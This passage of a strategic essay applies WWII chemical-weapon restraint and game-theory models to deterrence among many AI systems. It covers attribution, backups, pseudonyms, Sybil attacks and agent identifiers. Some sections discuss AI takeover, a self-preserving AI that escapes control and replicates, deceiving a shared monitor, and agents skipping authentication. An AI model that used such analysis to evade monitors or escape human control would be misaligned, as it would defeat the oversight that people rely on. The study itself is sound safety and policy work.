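One breach does not have to end the restraint, either. If the fifty give up only after a second violation in a year, the restraint has a 91 per cent chance of surviving the year. If they can overlook two, the figure is almost 99 per cent. The United States in effect overlooked violations in this way when it did not retaliate for Japan's use of gas in China. The gas war did not spread, but Chinese soldiers and civilians suffered the attacks. Tolerance also gives each actor a reason to break the restraint while the others keep it.

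Between two rivals, retaliation falls only on the one that broke the restraint. In a larger group, an actor that can retaliate only by abandoning its own restraint also harms those who complied. *When Punishment Pays* gives this as the reason reciprocity works well in pairs but breaks down in larger groups. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* adds that members who withdraw their cooperation also lose its benefits themselves.

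In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation among many players. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) summarises their finding that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related. In groups of a hundred or a thousand, reciprocity and kinship alone can hardly ever sustain cooperation.

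The figure of ten should not be applied directly to AI systems. Cooperation is hard to evolve partly because the first cooperators are surrounded by others who exploit them. Rival AI systems that had not yet used their worst weapons would all be holding back from the start.

Whether cooperation can spread also depends on how many others must cooperate before a member will. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Schonmann and Boyd, 2016) models members who keep cooperating only if a certain fraction of the group cooperated in the previous round. This strategy can spread when it is rare even if members are only modestly related, provided the fraction is small, but they must be highly related if it is close to the whole group. Relatedness matters because it makes members more likely to share a strategy. AI systems built from a common model might also share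 one, though the comparison is loose.

Schonmann and Boyd also point out that rewards and punishments can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms everyone in the group. A group of AI systems that could punish members for using a forbidden weapon could also punish them for letting in human inspectors.

Fast reactions helped pairs of students to cooperate, but Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation in continuous games fell as the number of players rose. They kept the main payoffs the same for every group size, so that cooperation was in theory no harder to sustain in larger groups. They attribute the fall to players' greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

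This uncertainty can grow quickly as the number of rivals rises. In Goldstein's example of limited and total war, a side should limit itself only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose an actor is 95 per cent sure of each of its rivals separately, and a single defector would end the restraint. With nine rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 63 per cent. With fourteen it is 49 per cent, so by Goldstein's threshold the actor should no longer hold back, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

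### Who does the punishing?

If the members can punish only the violator, those who complied no longer suffer. But punishing burdens whoever does it, and a member that leaves it to others benefits from the restraint without sharing that burden. Biologists and economists call such members second-order free riders. The group could punish them as well, but then someone has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on.

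Henrich and Boyd propose that the way people learn can keep punishment common. People copy successful neighbours, which favours free riders who leave punishment to others, but they also copy the majority. Once nearly everyone cooperates, violations happen only by mistake, so punishers rarely have to act and free riders gain very little by not punishing. In one case of the model, punishers lose half as much as the people they punish, and members make mistakes 1 per cent of the time. Copying the majority then needs only about half a per cent of the weight in people's learning to keep punishment common. Without punishment, it would need more than half the weight to sustain cooperation.

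Henrich and Boyd's argument is less reassuring for armed rivals. They assume that punishers lose less than those they punish, but a state or AI system that attacks a violator may be attacked in return and lose just as much. Their process also takes many rounds of learning, and a group of rivals may not survive its first serious breach.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive rival

Targeted punishment requires knowing whom to punish. When gas appeared on a battlefield in the Second World War, usually only one enemy could have released it. With many actors, the victim would also have to work out who was responsible.

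*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with cyberattacks in mind. The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a clue that may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

The defender gains by hitting the guilty party and suffers a net loss by hitting an innocent one. If that loss is three times the gain, the defender should retaliate only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. An attacker considers how much its own attack would raise its risk of reprisal. If false alarms would expose it to a 10 per cent risk anyway, and attacking would raise the risk to 60 per cent, only the increase of 50 percentage points deters it.

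To see how one attacker's behaviour affects another's, take two potential attackers, A and B, and a clue that points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. Leave false alarms aside. If A and B attack equally often, a clue pointing to B means that B is guilty with probability 80 per cent, and the defender retaliates. Now A becomes four times as active. Many of the clues that point to B now come from A's attacks, and the probability that B is guilty falls to 50 per cent:

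0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.5

The defender must be 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates, so it stops retaliating against B. B can now attack up to three times as often as before without the defender becoming sure enough to retaliate. A's aggression has made B more aggressive, although B has no interest in A's success and the two have not communicated.

Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more. The effect has a limit because suspicion depends on how active the attackers are relative to each other. If attackers A and B both attack four times as often, a clue pointing to B is as convincing as before.

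Attackers already exploit the difficulty of identifying them. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was an obvious suspect because of its earlier attacks. In the model, an attacker that can disguise itself prefers to imitate an aggressive, easily identified rival, because clues pointing to such a rival are especially convincing. Disguise would be even easier for an AI agent that could pose as many different agents.

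Honest mistakes can be dangerous too. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in military computers while the country was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators traced the attacks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The model ends once the defender has retaliated, so an innocent party hit by mistake cannot strike back. A real rival with serious weapons might well do so, which could start a second conflict while the original attacker went unpunished. Misattribution is therefore probably more dangerous in reality than in the model.

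### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can backfire on a defender if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In their example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

1. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. One kind of clue can come only from a Saudi attack. Another kind means that Israel is responsible with probability 76 per cent. Iran retaliates in both cases, so each country attacks only when it has a strong motive. That is 80 per cent of Israel's opportunities and half of Saudi Arabia's.
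2. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones.
3. A clue pointing to Saudi Arabia no longer proves much, so Iran stops retaliating for it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity.
4. Some of the additional Saudi attacks look Israeli. The probability that an apparently Israeli attack really came from Israel falls to about 62 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating for those as well.
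5. Israel now attacks at every opportunity too, and Iran never retaliates.

Greater certainty can also do harm, even with a single suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but it can find the code in only a quarter of their attacks. An attack that comes from a North Korean server but lacks the code now looks more like a false alarm than before. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, the defender becomes less willing to retaliate for such attacks, and the attacker's rate of attack rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Developers could create the same problem by giving their AI agents signatures that appear in only some of the agents' actions, because an attack without a signature would then seem less likely to have come from a marked agent.

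Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. Fewer false alarms do so by making every clue more convincing. Better detection does so if the defender can still identify the culprits just as well, or if the newly detected attacks could have come from only one source. All these results assume the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is.

Giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence. An unsure defender may choose it because a mistake would do less harm, but attackers who expect the milder response have less to fear. In Baliga and colleagues' model, adding a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, though they acknowledge that they leave out dangers such as making nuclear first use seem normal.

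Binding commitments help here, but promising harsher retaliation in every case is not the best commitment. A defender that can commit itself in advance should retaliate more readily after some clues, and no attacker will then attack more than before. After very ambiguous clues, it may do better to retaliate less. It should concentrate its extra threats on the rivals most likely to change their behaviour, who may not be the most aggressive.

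### How many AI rivals would there be?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will contain one dominant AI system or several, which they call the polarity problem. Their answer depends on three lengths of time: how long the first advanced system needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower any undefended rival, how long after the first system the second one appears, and how long the second system then needs to prepare a defence. The first system wins outright if its attack takes less time to prepare than the lag and the defence combined.

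If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes six days and a defence takes three, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, while a defence still takes three, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. The time the systems take to become dangerous makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see some reason to expect a single winner. An attacker with modest resources has an advantage in computer security because it needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. But greater investment may favour the defender, who can eventually find and repair most weaknesses. More developers would also shorten the lag between the first system and the second.

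If one system wins outright, fear of reprisal cannot restrain it, because nobody is left to retaliate. But this result follows largely from the model's assumptions that the first system attacks as soon as it can and that a successful attack leaves its victim permanently powerless. A state with hidden or well-protected weapons might still be able to retaliate after losing the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first to build AGI would completely dominate the losers. If it did not, the losers could resist together and might catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that states may start a preventive war if they merely believe that a rival's AGI would let it dominate them. That belief could therefore end the restraint before anyone knew whether it was true.

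Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several AI systems would be safer for humanity than one. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant system will probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population of systems will, and people could form alliances with those. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might become casualties of a long conflict between AI systems.

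The case for many AI systems depends on what a typical population would contain, but a restraint that one breach can end holds only if every system keeps it. Five friendly systems out of fifty could be valuable allies, but they could not stop one of the other forty-five from using a forbidden weapon.

The number of AI systems may differ greatly from the number of actors whose restraint matters. A company that ran a million agents but kept every dangerous action under central control, as wartime leaders did with gas, would count as one actor. If it instead gave each customer control over an agent able to do serious harm, there would be as many actors as customers.

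### Blocs, monitors and shared punishment

Grouping fifty actors into two blocs helps only if the blocs can control their members. If each actor still has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the restraint in a given year, the chance of a year without a breach is about 60 per cent, and a breach may now draw in both blocs. If the blocs can prevent nine breaches out of ten, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. The Second World War pledges worked under favourable conditions, because a few governments on each side owned nearly all the gas and kept tight control of it.

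A shared inspector could make larger groups easier to manage. Fifty actors would need 1,225 separate arrangements to all inspect one another, but only fifty with a shared inspector. The lysine cartel used its trade association in much this way.

The results on attribution suggest that such a monitor should give priority to reducing false alarms and identifying culprits, since one that detected more attacks but confused their sources could leave everyone less safe. In some cases it would do better not to report an attack, if the evidence was too weak for anyone to retaliate against the real attacker but would cast doubt on clues against others. The monitor would not have that option after a blackout, because the victim would already know that something had happened.

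Relying on one monitor also means that a single false accusation may lead all the other members to retaliate together. Any member that wants to destroy a rival therefore has a strong reason to deceive the monitor. Several monitors with different sensors and software would be harder to fool, but their findings might conflict.

A group could punish every suspect instead of identifying the attacker. No member could then escape punishment by letting a more aggressive one take the blame, but members that complied would be punished for attacks they did not make. If that happened often, they would have little more to lose by attacking, as happens between two rivals when false alarms are frequent.

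Sharing the work of punishment is more promising. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a model by Boyd in which members first signal that they are willing to punish, then act together if enough have signaled, so no member has to face the violator alone. Signaling requires a small sacrifice, but one large enough that a member does not benefit from signaling and then failing to act.

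AI agents might be able to make promises to join a reprisal binding. Each could run a program that joined only if, say, ten others had bound themselves to do the same. If exactly eleven were willing, each would know that the reprisal would fail without it, so none could leave the work to the others. If thirty were willing, any one of them could drop out without stopping the reprisal, but if all of them reasoned that way, there would be no reprisal. The group could solve this by choosing the eleven in advance, but the violator would then know whom to disable first.

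## What does reprisal mean for an agent that can be copied?

Nobody in the Second World War could restore a ruined city, a lost army or a dead leader from a backup. Everyone also knew roughly who would bear a reprisal, and Germany could not have escaped one for a gas attack by carrying on elsewhere under another name.

Much of an AI agent is a file of weights, the numbers set during training. Its operator can store copies of that file and start the agent again on other machines. If a violator disables all eleven agents chosen to punish it, eleven copies may therefore replace them.

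### Backups and the survivable reply

Brodie wanted atomic forces dispersed and put underground so that they would survive a first strike. Dispersing software is much cheaper. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying any one backup, independently of the others. With ten backups, the chance that at least one survives is 65 per cent. With fifty, it is 99.5 per cent.

Secure backups also take away some of the pressure to reply quickly, which leaves time to check for a false alarm.

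But identical backups share their flaws. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker knows a weakness common to all of them, the chance that any survive can't exceed 95 per cent, no matter how many there are. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe a similar problem for American nuclear forces in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. AI might find ways to defeat a weapon faster than its owners can adapt, since a new class of submarine takes about a decade to build. The three writers think a wide variety of weapons is a safer bet than protecting the existing ones, but warn that this could start an arms race.

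An agent restored from a surviving file can retaliate only if it has computers, electricity and a connection to whatever it would use to retaliate. It also needs information about the attack, which a backup made beforehand doesn't contain. The victim must therefore protect its records of the attack as carefully as the agent itself.

More backups also make theft more likely. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 10 per cent with ten backups and 39 per cent with fifty. A rival with a stolen copy could search it for weaknesses for as long as it liked, without the sealed environment that would limit what it learned from an agreed inspection.

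### What a reprisal could still destroy

Backups protect the attacker too. In the earlier example, first use brought a gain of 1 a month and a reprisal brought a loss of 4 a month. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a month, that loss is worth 80 today if it lasts forever. But if the reprisal only deletes the attacking agent, and its operator restores it within a week, the loss is worth about 1. The threat of deletion would not deter the agent, because once restored it can go back to collecting a gain worth nearly 20.

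A threat against the agent's resources would be a stronger deterrent. Copying an agent does not copy the chips and power stations it runs on, and a destroyed data centre may take years to replace. Losing one would hurt an agent that wanted to run faster or in greater numbers, as well as a firm that rented the machines to others.

Rivals could also threaten the agent's goals. If it wanted a research project to succeed, they could threaten to wreck the project. They would first have to learn what the agent wanted, but an agent that opens its code to prove its peaceful intentions may also reveal its goals.

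The remaining target is the principal, the person, firm or state the agent acts for. A state has cities it cannot restore, so the wartime threat would work much as before, as long as the state controlled its agents. If an agent malfunctioned or someone hijacked it, the reprisal would fall on people who had not chosen the attack and might have been unable to stop it. If the agent did not care about its principal, threatening the principal would not restrain it.

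### Starting again under a new name

A rival can direct a reprisal at any of these targets only if it can connect them to the agent that attacked. Japan could not escape reprisal for using gas in China by becoming a different country, but an AI agent might do something similar by abandoning its accounts and opening new ones.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how being able to change names easily affects cooperation. Players from a large population meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

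If names were fixed, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. This would sustain full cooperation as long as no more than half the players left each round. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat, take the 2 points, and return as a newcomer.

One remedy is for everyone to stop cooperating permanently after any defection, but then a single mistake ends cooperation for the whole population. A more robust remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. A cheat that returns under a new name has to go through this again, which removes the gain from cheating.

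Honest newcomers lose out too, because established players must be better off than newcomers or they would have nothing to lose by cheating and starting again. Average payoffs are about 5 per cent lower than under full cooperation if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 14 per cent lower if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30 per cent of players leave each round.

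Rival AI systems could, without attacking an unfamiliar agent, keep it out of markets, networks and shared computers until it had built up a good record. This would restrain an agent that needed to go on dealing with others, but not one that could take everything it wanted in a single strike. A patient attacker could also build up good records under fifty names in advance and use one for each attack.

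An entry fee high enough to deter rich players will keep out poorer ones, and Friedman and Resnick point out that even the best fee may fail to deter the richest. A fee that ordinary users could afford would hardly deter a firm that spends billions on computing.

### One agent posing as many

An agent can also use several names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard this is to prevent among strangers on a network when no central authority vouches for them. Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest member the group accepts can solve a thousand puzzles at once and pass as a thousand members. If the group tests its members one after another, even a weak attacker can pass as any number.

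Letting members vouch for newcomers may make matters worse. If ten members can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, an attacker with ten false members in the group can admit as many more as it likes.

This would undermine the shared reprisals discussed earlier, in which each agent joins only if ten others have bound themselves to do the same. An attacker could supply the ten promises itself. The victim would then expect ten other agents to join its reprisal, but none would.

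Friedman and Resnick propose a trusted intermediary that can certify a single name for each player in each setting without learning which name belongs to whom. In their analogy, the player seals its chosen name in an envelope with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter inside. Everyone else can then treat uncertified names with suspicion.

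A group could use such a certificate to shut out a violator, but not to determine whom to strike in reply. The intermediary must also decide what counts as one player. This is easy for a human, but two copies of an agent have an equal claim to be the original. Certifying principals makes more sense for reprisals, since states are much harder to copy than their agents. Firms fall in between, because they can set up subsidiaries.

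### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would link to information about the instance, including past incidents and any instances that created it or that it created. An investigator who caught one of a thousand copies could then trace the original instance.

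A useful identifier must be hard to alter in transit, hard to forge in someone else's name, and hard for the wrong instance to use. Digital signatures help, but whoever checks the identifier must still trust its issuer. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, and thought that instances without identifiers should still be able to use services. Optional identifiers may suit shopping and banking, but an agent planning a forbidden attack would go without one.

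Existing tools identify an agent's model or the computer process running it more easily than they identify the agent itself. A digital fingerprint of the weights is the same for every copy. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. A certificate for the running process can show that a trusted program is running, but not what it will do next. They also find that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement, and they cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated their agents as having separate identities. Another 45.6 per cent ran them on shared access keys.

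In November 2026 the Linux Foundation took over Agent Name Service, which ties an agent's identity to an internet domain name. Eleven organisations support the service, but its specifications are still drafts. After an internet standards meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that engineers had not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. She also warned that identifiers could let services link a person's activities across many settings. A victim considering a reprisal would want that link to the principal, so protecting privacy could weaken deterrence.

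Agents may also fail to use the tools they have. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test of mutual authentication in which agents built on language models occasionally agreed to skip the authentication.

### Copies that decide alike

Copying might also produce restraint without any threat. Suppose two exact copies of an agent work for different principals and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of code reading, choosing at the same moment. As before, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

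According to one argument, each copy should attack, because its choice cannot affect its twin's and attacking earns one point more whatever the twin does. The opposing argument is that each should hold back, because two copies reasoning in the same way from the same information will reach the same answer. They will then earn either 3 points each by holding back or 1 each by attacking.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should attack a copy of itself. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, so it should attack. Evidential decision theory leads to holding back, because the agent also considers what its choice indicates about the rest of the world. Being copies does not ensure that the agents will hold back, since two copies that both accept the causal argument will both attack.

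Similar but not identical agents are a harder case, even for those who accept the second argument. Let a be the chance that the rival holds back if the agent itself does, and b the chance that the rival holds back if the agent attacks. The agent can then expect:

hold back: 3a

attack: 4b + (1 − b) = 1 + 3b

Holding back is better only if a − b is more than a third. The difference is 1 for exact twins and 0 for two strangers.

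Similar habits are easy to mistake for this kind of link. Two agents that each attack 90 per cent of the time, independently, will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, but a − b is still zero because neither agent can infer anything about the other's choice from its own.

Real copies would have different instructions from their principals and different memories. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs even from the same input. One copy might also be about to lose its ability to retaliate while the other was safe, so the same reasoning could lead them to different choices. An agent that noticed any of these differences might decide that it could no longer expect its rival to choose as it did.

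A principal that knew the rival's copy would hold back out of kinship could also exploit the link by secretly retraining its own copy to attack, collecting 4 points. Correlated choice is therefore a poor substitute for the ability to retaliate after an attack, though it could help where neither side has tampered with its agent and both sides know this.

### Copying a rival's abilities

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

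If abilities leak quickly, perhaps no side can stay far enough ahead to attack without fearing a reply. Sources disagree about how much distillation, which means training one model on another's output, has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the first supports tighter controls and the second gives Chinese engineers more credit.

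Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Even on the American official's account, distillation would not reliably keep rivals level. A follower needs the leader's outputs, and it can't get them from a model the leader keeps secret. Each side also has the most reason to hide the abilities most likely to tempt it into a first strike. Distillation doesn't supply computers either, so a follower with an equally good model may be able to run far fewer copies of it. Leakage probably does more to keep rivals level in ordinary abilities than in the ones that would decide a conflict.

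Copying also increases the number of actors able to do harm, which makes restraint harder to maintain if a single breach can end it. If the formulas for Germany's nerve agents had spread to twenty countries, Germany would have lost its lead, but many more governments would have had to refrain from using gas for the restraint to last.

### An AI that copies itself

Reprisal is hardest to use against an AI that has escaped human control and can spread to new machines by itself. Generous and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that deterrence might make no sense against such an AI. Deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs them and changes its behaviour. They think a capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have the necessary incentives, and that sanctions, legal liability and even force may stop working once it can replicate and secure its own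 computers and energy.

They are right that destroying one copy would achieve little. But an AI able to do all this could presumably notice a threat and weigh it, and one that tries to preserve itself has something to lose. It needs computers to run on and time to carry out its plans. Others may also be able to obstruct any goals it has in the world. Some such systems would still be hard to deter. Clifton notes that an agent with a taste for risk will accept a greater chance of loss from conflict, and that an unforgiving one would rather punish a rival indefinitely than settle for less than it wants.

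Suppose the AI runs a thousand copies and adds 10 per cent more each week by renting or stealing computers. If defenders shut down 5 per cent of the copies each week, it will have nearly ten thousand after a year. If they shut down 15 per cent, it will have about thirty. Defenders who can choose between the two rates can make a serious threat, because they could tolerate the AI while it behaves and hunt it down if it attacks.

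A threat of reprisal deters only if it comes with a promise not to attack a side that holds back. That promise would be hard for an uncontrolled AI to believe, because people would want to remove it however well it behaved, particularly if it would be ten times as large in a year. If the AI expects them to hunt it down anyway, it gains nothing by holding back. Generous and colleagues recommend measures such as monitoring, better secrecy and teams prepared in advance, which might find and stop such an AI but do not give it a reason for restraint.

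The AI, too, would have trouble making a believable promise. It might hold back only until it had spread too widely for anyone to threaten it, and a year of good behaviour would look the same whether or not it meant to keep its promise. It would also have to answer for all its copies. If one copy broke the agreement, the others could say that it had changed and no longer acted for them, and the defenders might be unable to check.

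## What changes when new means of harm need no arms industry?

Armies needed factories to make poison gas, and shells, ships, masks and treated clothing to use it. These requirements limited its use even before anyone considered how the enemy might retaliate. A runaway AI, by contrast, could multiply as fast as it found computers to run on.

### What it took to have gas ready

In June 1940 the United States had about 640 tons of mustard gas and, by SIPRI's estimate, perhaps twice that weight in chemical agents overall. It opened 13 new plants on the way to its eventual 135,000 tons. Germany began building a nerve agent factory in Silesia in January 1940 and needed about two years to get it fully working.

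Weekly writes that by mid-1943 German factories were producing up to 12,000 tons of agents a month. That looks more like their capacity than their usual output, since at that rate they could have made Germany's whole wartime supply, about 70,000 tons, in six months. SIPRI reports that the factories ran on average at 10 to 12 per cent of capacity. Germany stored much of the agent in bulk, and later in the war it ran short of shell casings to fill. Speer testified that he had diverted raw materials away from the gas factories.

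A country that started a gas war also had to protect its own people. Britain had issued 38 million masks by 1939. Germany had distributed 28 million by the end of 1942, and 25 million Germans still had no protection in 1945. For the Normandy landings, the Allies sent masks and treated clothing across the Channel, with large reserves of both. When the Germans did not use gas, the Allies turned some of the clothing treatment plants into laundries.

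The plans for invading the Japanese island of Kyushu in 1945 show how much supply gas warfare required. The Americans wanted 32,000 tons of gas weapons on hand just to be able to retaliate for sixty days. Planners estimated that using gas first would take four times as much as retaliating, which implies about 128,000 tons. Japan was in a much worse position. The US Army's historians remarked that a supply system unable to feed Japanese troops in New Guinea could hardly have supported gas warfare.

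The time needed to produce gas mattered as much as the expense. Expanding a gas factory took many months, so to start a gas war in 1944 or 1945 the Allies would have had to commit workers and equipment in late 1942 or 1943, when they were not yet sure of winning. Only the United States had industry to spare. By the time the Allies had little to fear from German retaliation, their stocks were too small or too scattered to make starting a gas war worthwhile.

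These obstacles existed partly because the armies had little interest in gas, and governments that wanted it more would have built more. But a government that had neglected gas for years could not quickly build what it needed to use it.

### What a visible cost tells a rival

Expensive preparations can also make a threat more believable. In 1997 Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make its threats believable. It can sink costs, spending something it will not recover whatever happens, which shows how much it cares. Or it can tie its hands, arranging to suffer a loss if it fails to do what it said.

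Slantchev (2004) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing an army has two effects. The state pays for the troops whether or not it fights, and because the troops improve its chance of winning, it has more reason to fight if its rival refuses to yield.

Suppose a state wants a territory worth 0.8 to it, and fighting would cost it 0.3. Its rival has spent 0.2 on mobilizing forces, and the state's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces mobilized. If the state spends 0.05 on forces, it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and expects 0.16 − 0.3 = −0.14 from war, so its threat to fight is a bluff. If it spends 0.2, its chance rises to 50 per cent and it expects 0.1, so it would rather fight than back down. If it spent the extra 0.15 on parades instead, it might show how much it cared about the territory, but it would still expect −0.14 from war.

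Slantchev's model can also end in war. If the rival values the territory equally and has the same costs, it too now expects 0.1 from fighting. Both sides have armed enough to prefer war to backing down, but neither has armed enough to make the other give way, so they fight even though each knows exactly how strong the other is.

A gas stockpile worked in a similar way, because it made retaliation possible and more useful. By Weekly's account, Britain had enough gas to carry out Churchill's public threat to Germany a few months before he made it. Masks helped too, since people who had them stood to lose less in a gas war. But Churchill had worried that a pledge to retaliate would sound like a threat, and he worried about masks too. In January 1941 he told his chiefs of staff that newspapers and the BBC should not seem to be "making a fuss about antigas arrangements".

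Spending on weapons deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Germany kept its nerve agent factory so secret that the weapons added almost nothing to Allied fears of German retaliation. The case also shows that an arms industry does not always reveal a country's weapons to its enemies.

### Weapons made late, cheaply and in secret

A program that could shut down a rival's power grid might need no special factory. An AI developer could produce it on computers it already owned, perhaps within days of deciding to, and copy it at almost no expense. This would remove several of the wartime obstacles at once.

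The first thing to disappear would be the evidence that a threat can be carried out. In the earlier model, with a loss four times the gain, a prompt reprisal deterred an attack if its probability was at least 20 per cent. Suppose a victim with the means to reply would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but its rival thinks there is only a one in five chance that it has them. The rival then puts the chance of a reprisal at 18 per cent, and attacks. The rival may be wrong about the victim's means, but the victim has no factories or stockpiles to show as proof.

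A state that proves it can break into a rival's power stations could lose that ability, because the rival would learn what to repair. Britain, by contrast, could have let a German officer inspect its mustard gas without losing any of it. Inspection by sealed copies, discussed earlier, might allow proof without revealing the method, but each side would have to trust the arrangement with some of its most valuable secrets.

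A government could also wait until it was desperate before making the weapon. With gas, desperate leaders had to rely on what had been prepared earlier, but software can be produced with much less delay. It also requires fewer people who might obstruct an order, as Speer said he did, because a small team with capable AI agents could do work that once passed through mines, chemical plants and railways.

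Gas trials and factory building fed the mutual suspicions of 1939. Software would produce fewer such signs, which would be a benefit. But a state that sees no preparations can infer little from their absence, and may prepare for the worst anyway.

### Leads that appear suddenly

The balance in gas warfare depended largely on bomber fleets and on airfields within reach of the enemy's cities, so it shifted slowly enough for both sides to follow much of the change.

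AI abilities may grow with much less for outsiders to observe. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic. He said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and that outsiders had generally overestimated this number. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research on them, even if training runs did not become much larger.

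Counting chips would not reveal a lead of this kind. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above the company's best public one. Outsiders could see the gap because Anthropic chose to publish it.

The charts came from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss would give rivals a common scale, but it leaves out the second stage, in which developers train models to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in the abilities that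 matter most in a conflict.

Direct tests are also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, was given unusual access to Anthropic for another assessment and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP 2026). But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could not publish most of the evidence it considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right. A developer may therefore not know how large its own lead is, let alone be able to reassure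 a rival about it.

### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

A sudden lead gives the state falling behind a reason to fight before its chance of winning drops. In the earlier bargaining example, a war would destroy a fifth of something worth 1, and a side with an even chance of winning expected 0.4 from fighting. Suppose each year's use of the disputed thing is worth 0.05, and one state's chance of winning will drop from 50 to 5 per cent within a year. Fighting after the drop would bring it only 0.04, and its rival would have no reason to concede more. Even if the rival let it have all of this year's use, waiting would be worth only about 0.09, compared with 0.4 from fighting now.

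The rival can offer enough concessions to keep the peace as long as the weaker state's chance of winning falls by no more than about four percentage points in a year. Germany and Japan declined while they were already at war, so their cases do not test this argument, but they give some idea of how slowly factories and bomber fleets usually change the military balance.

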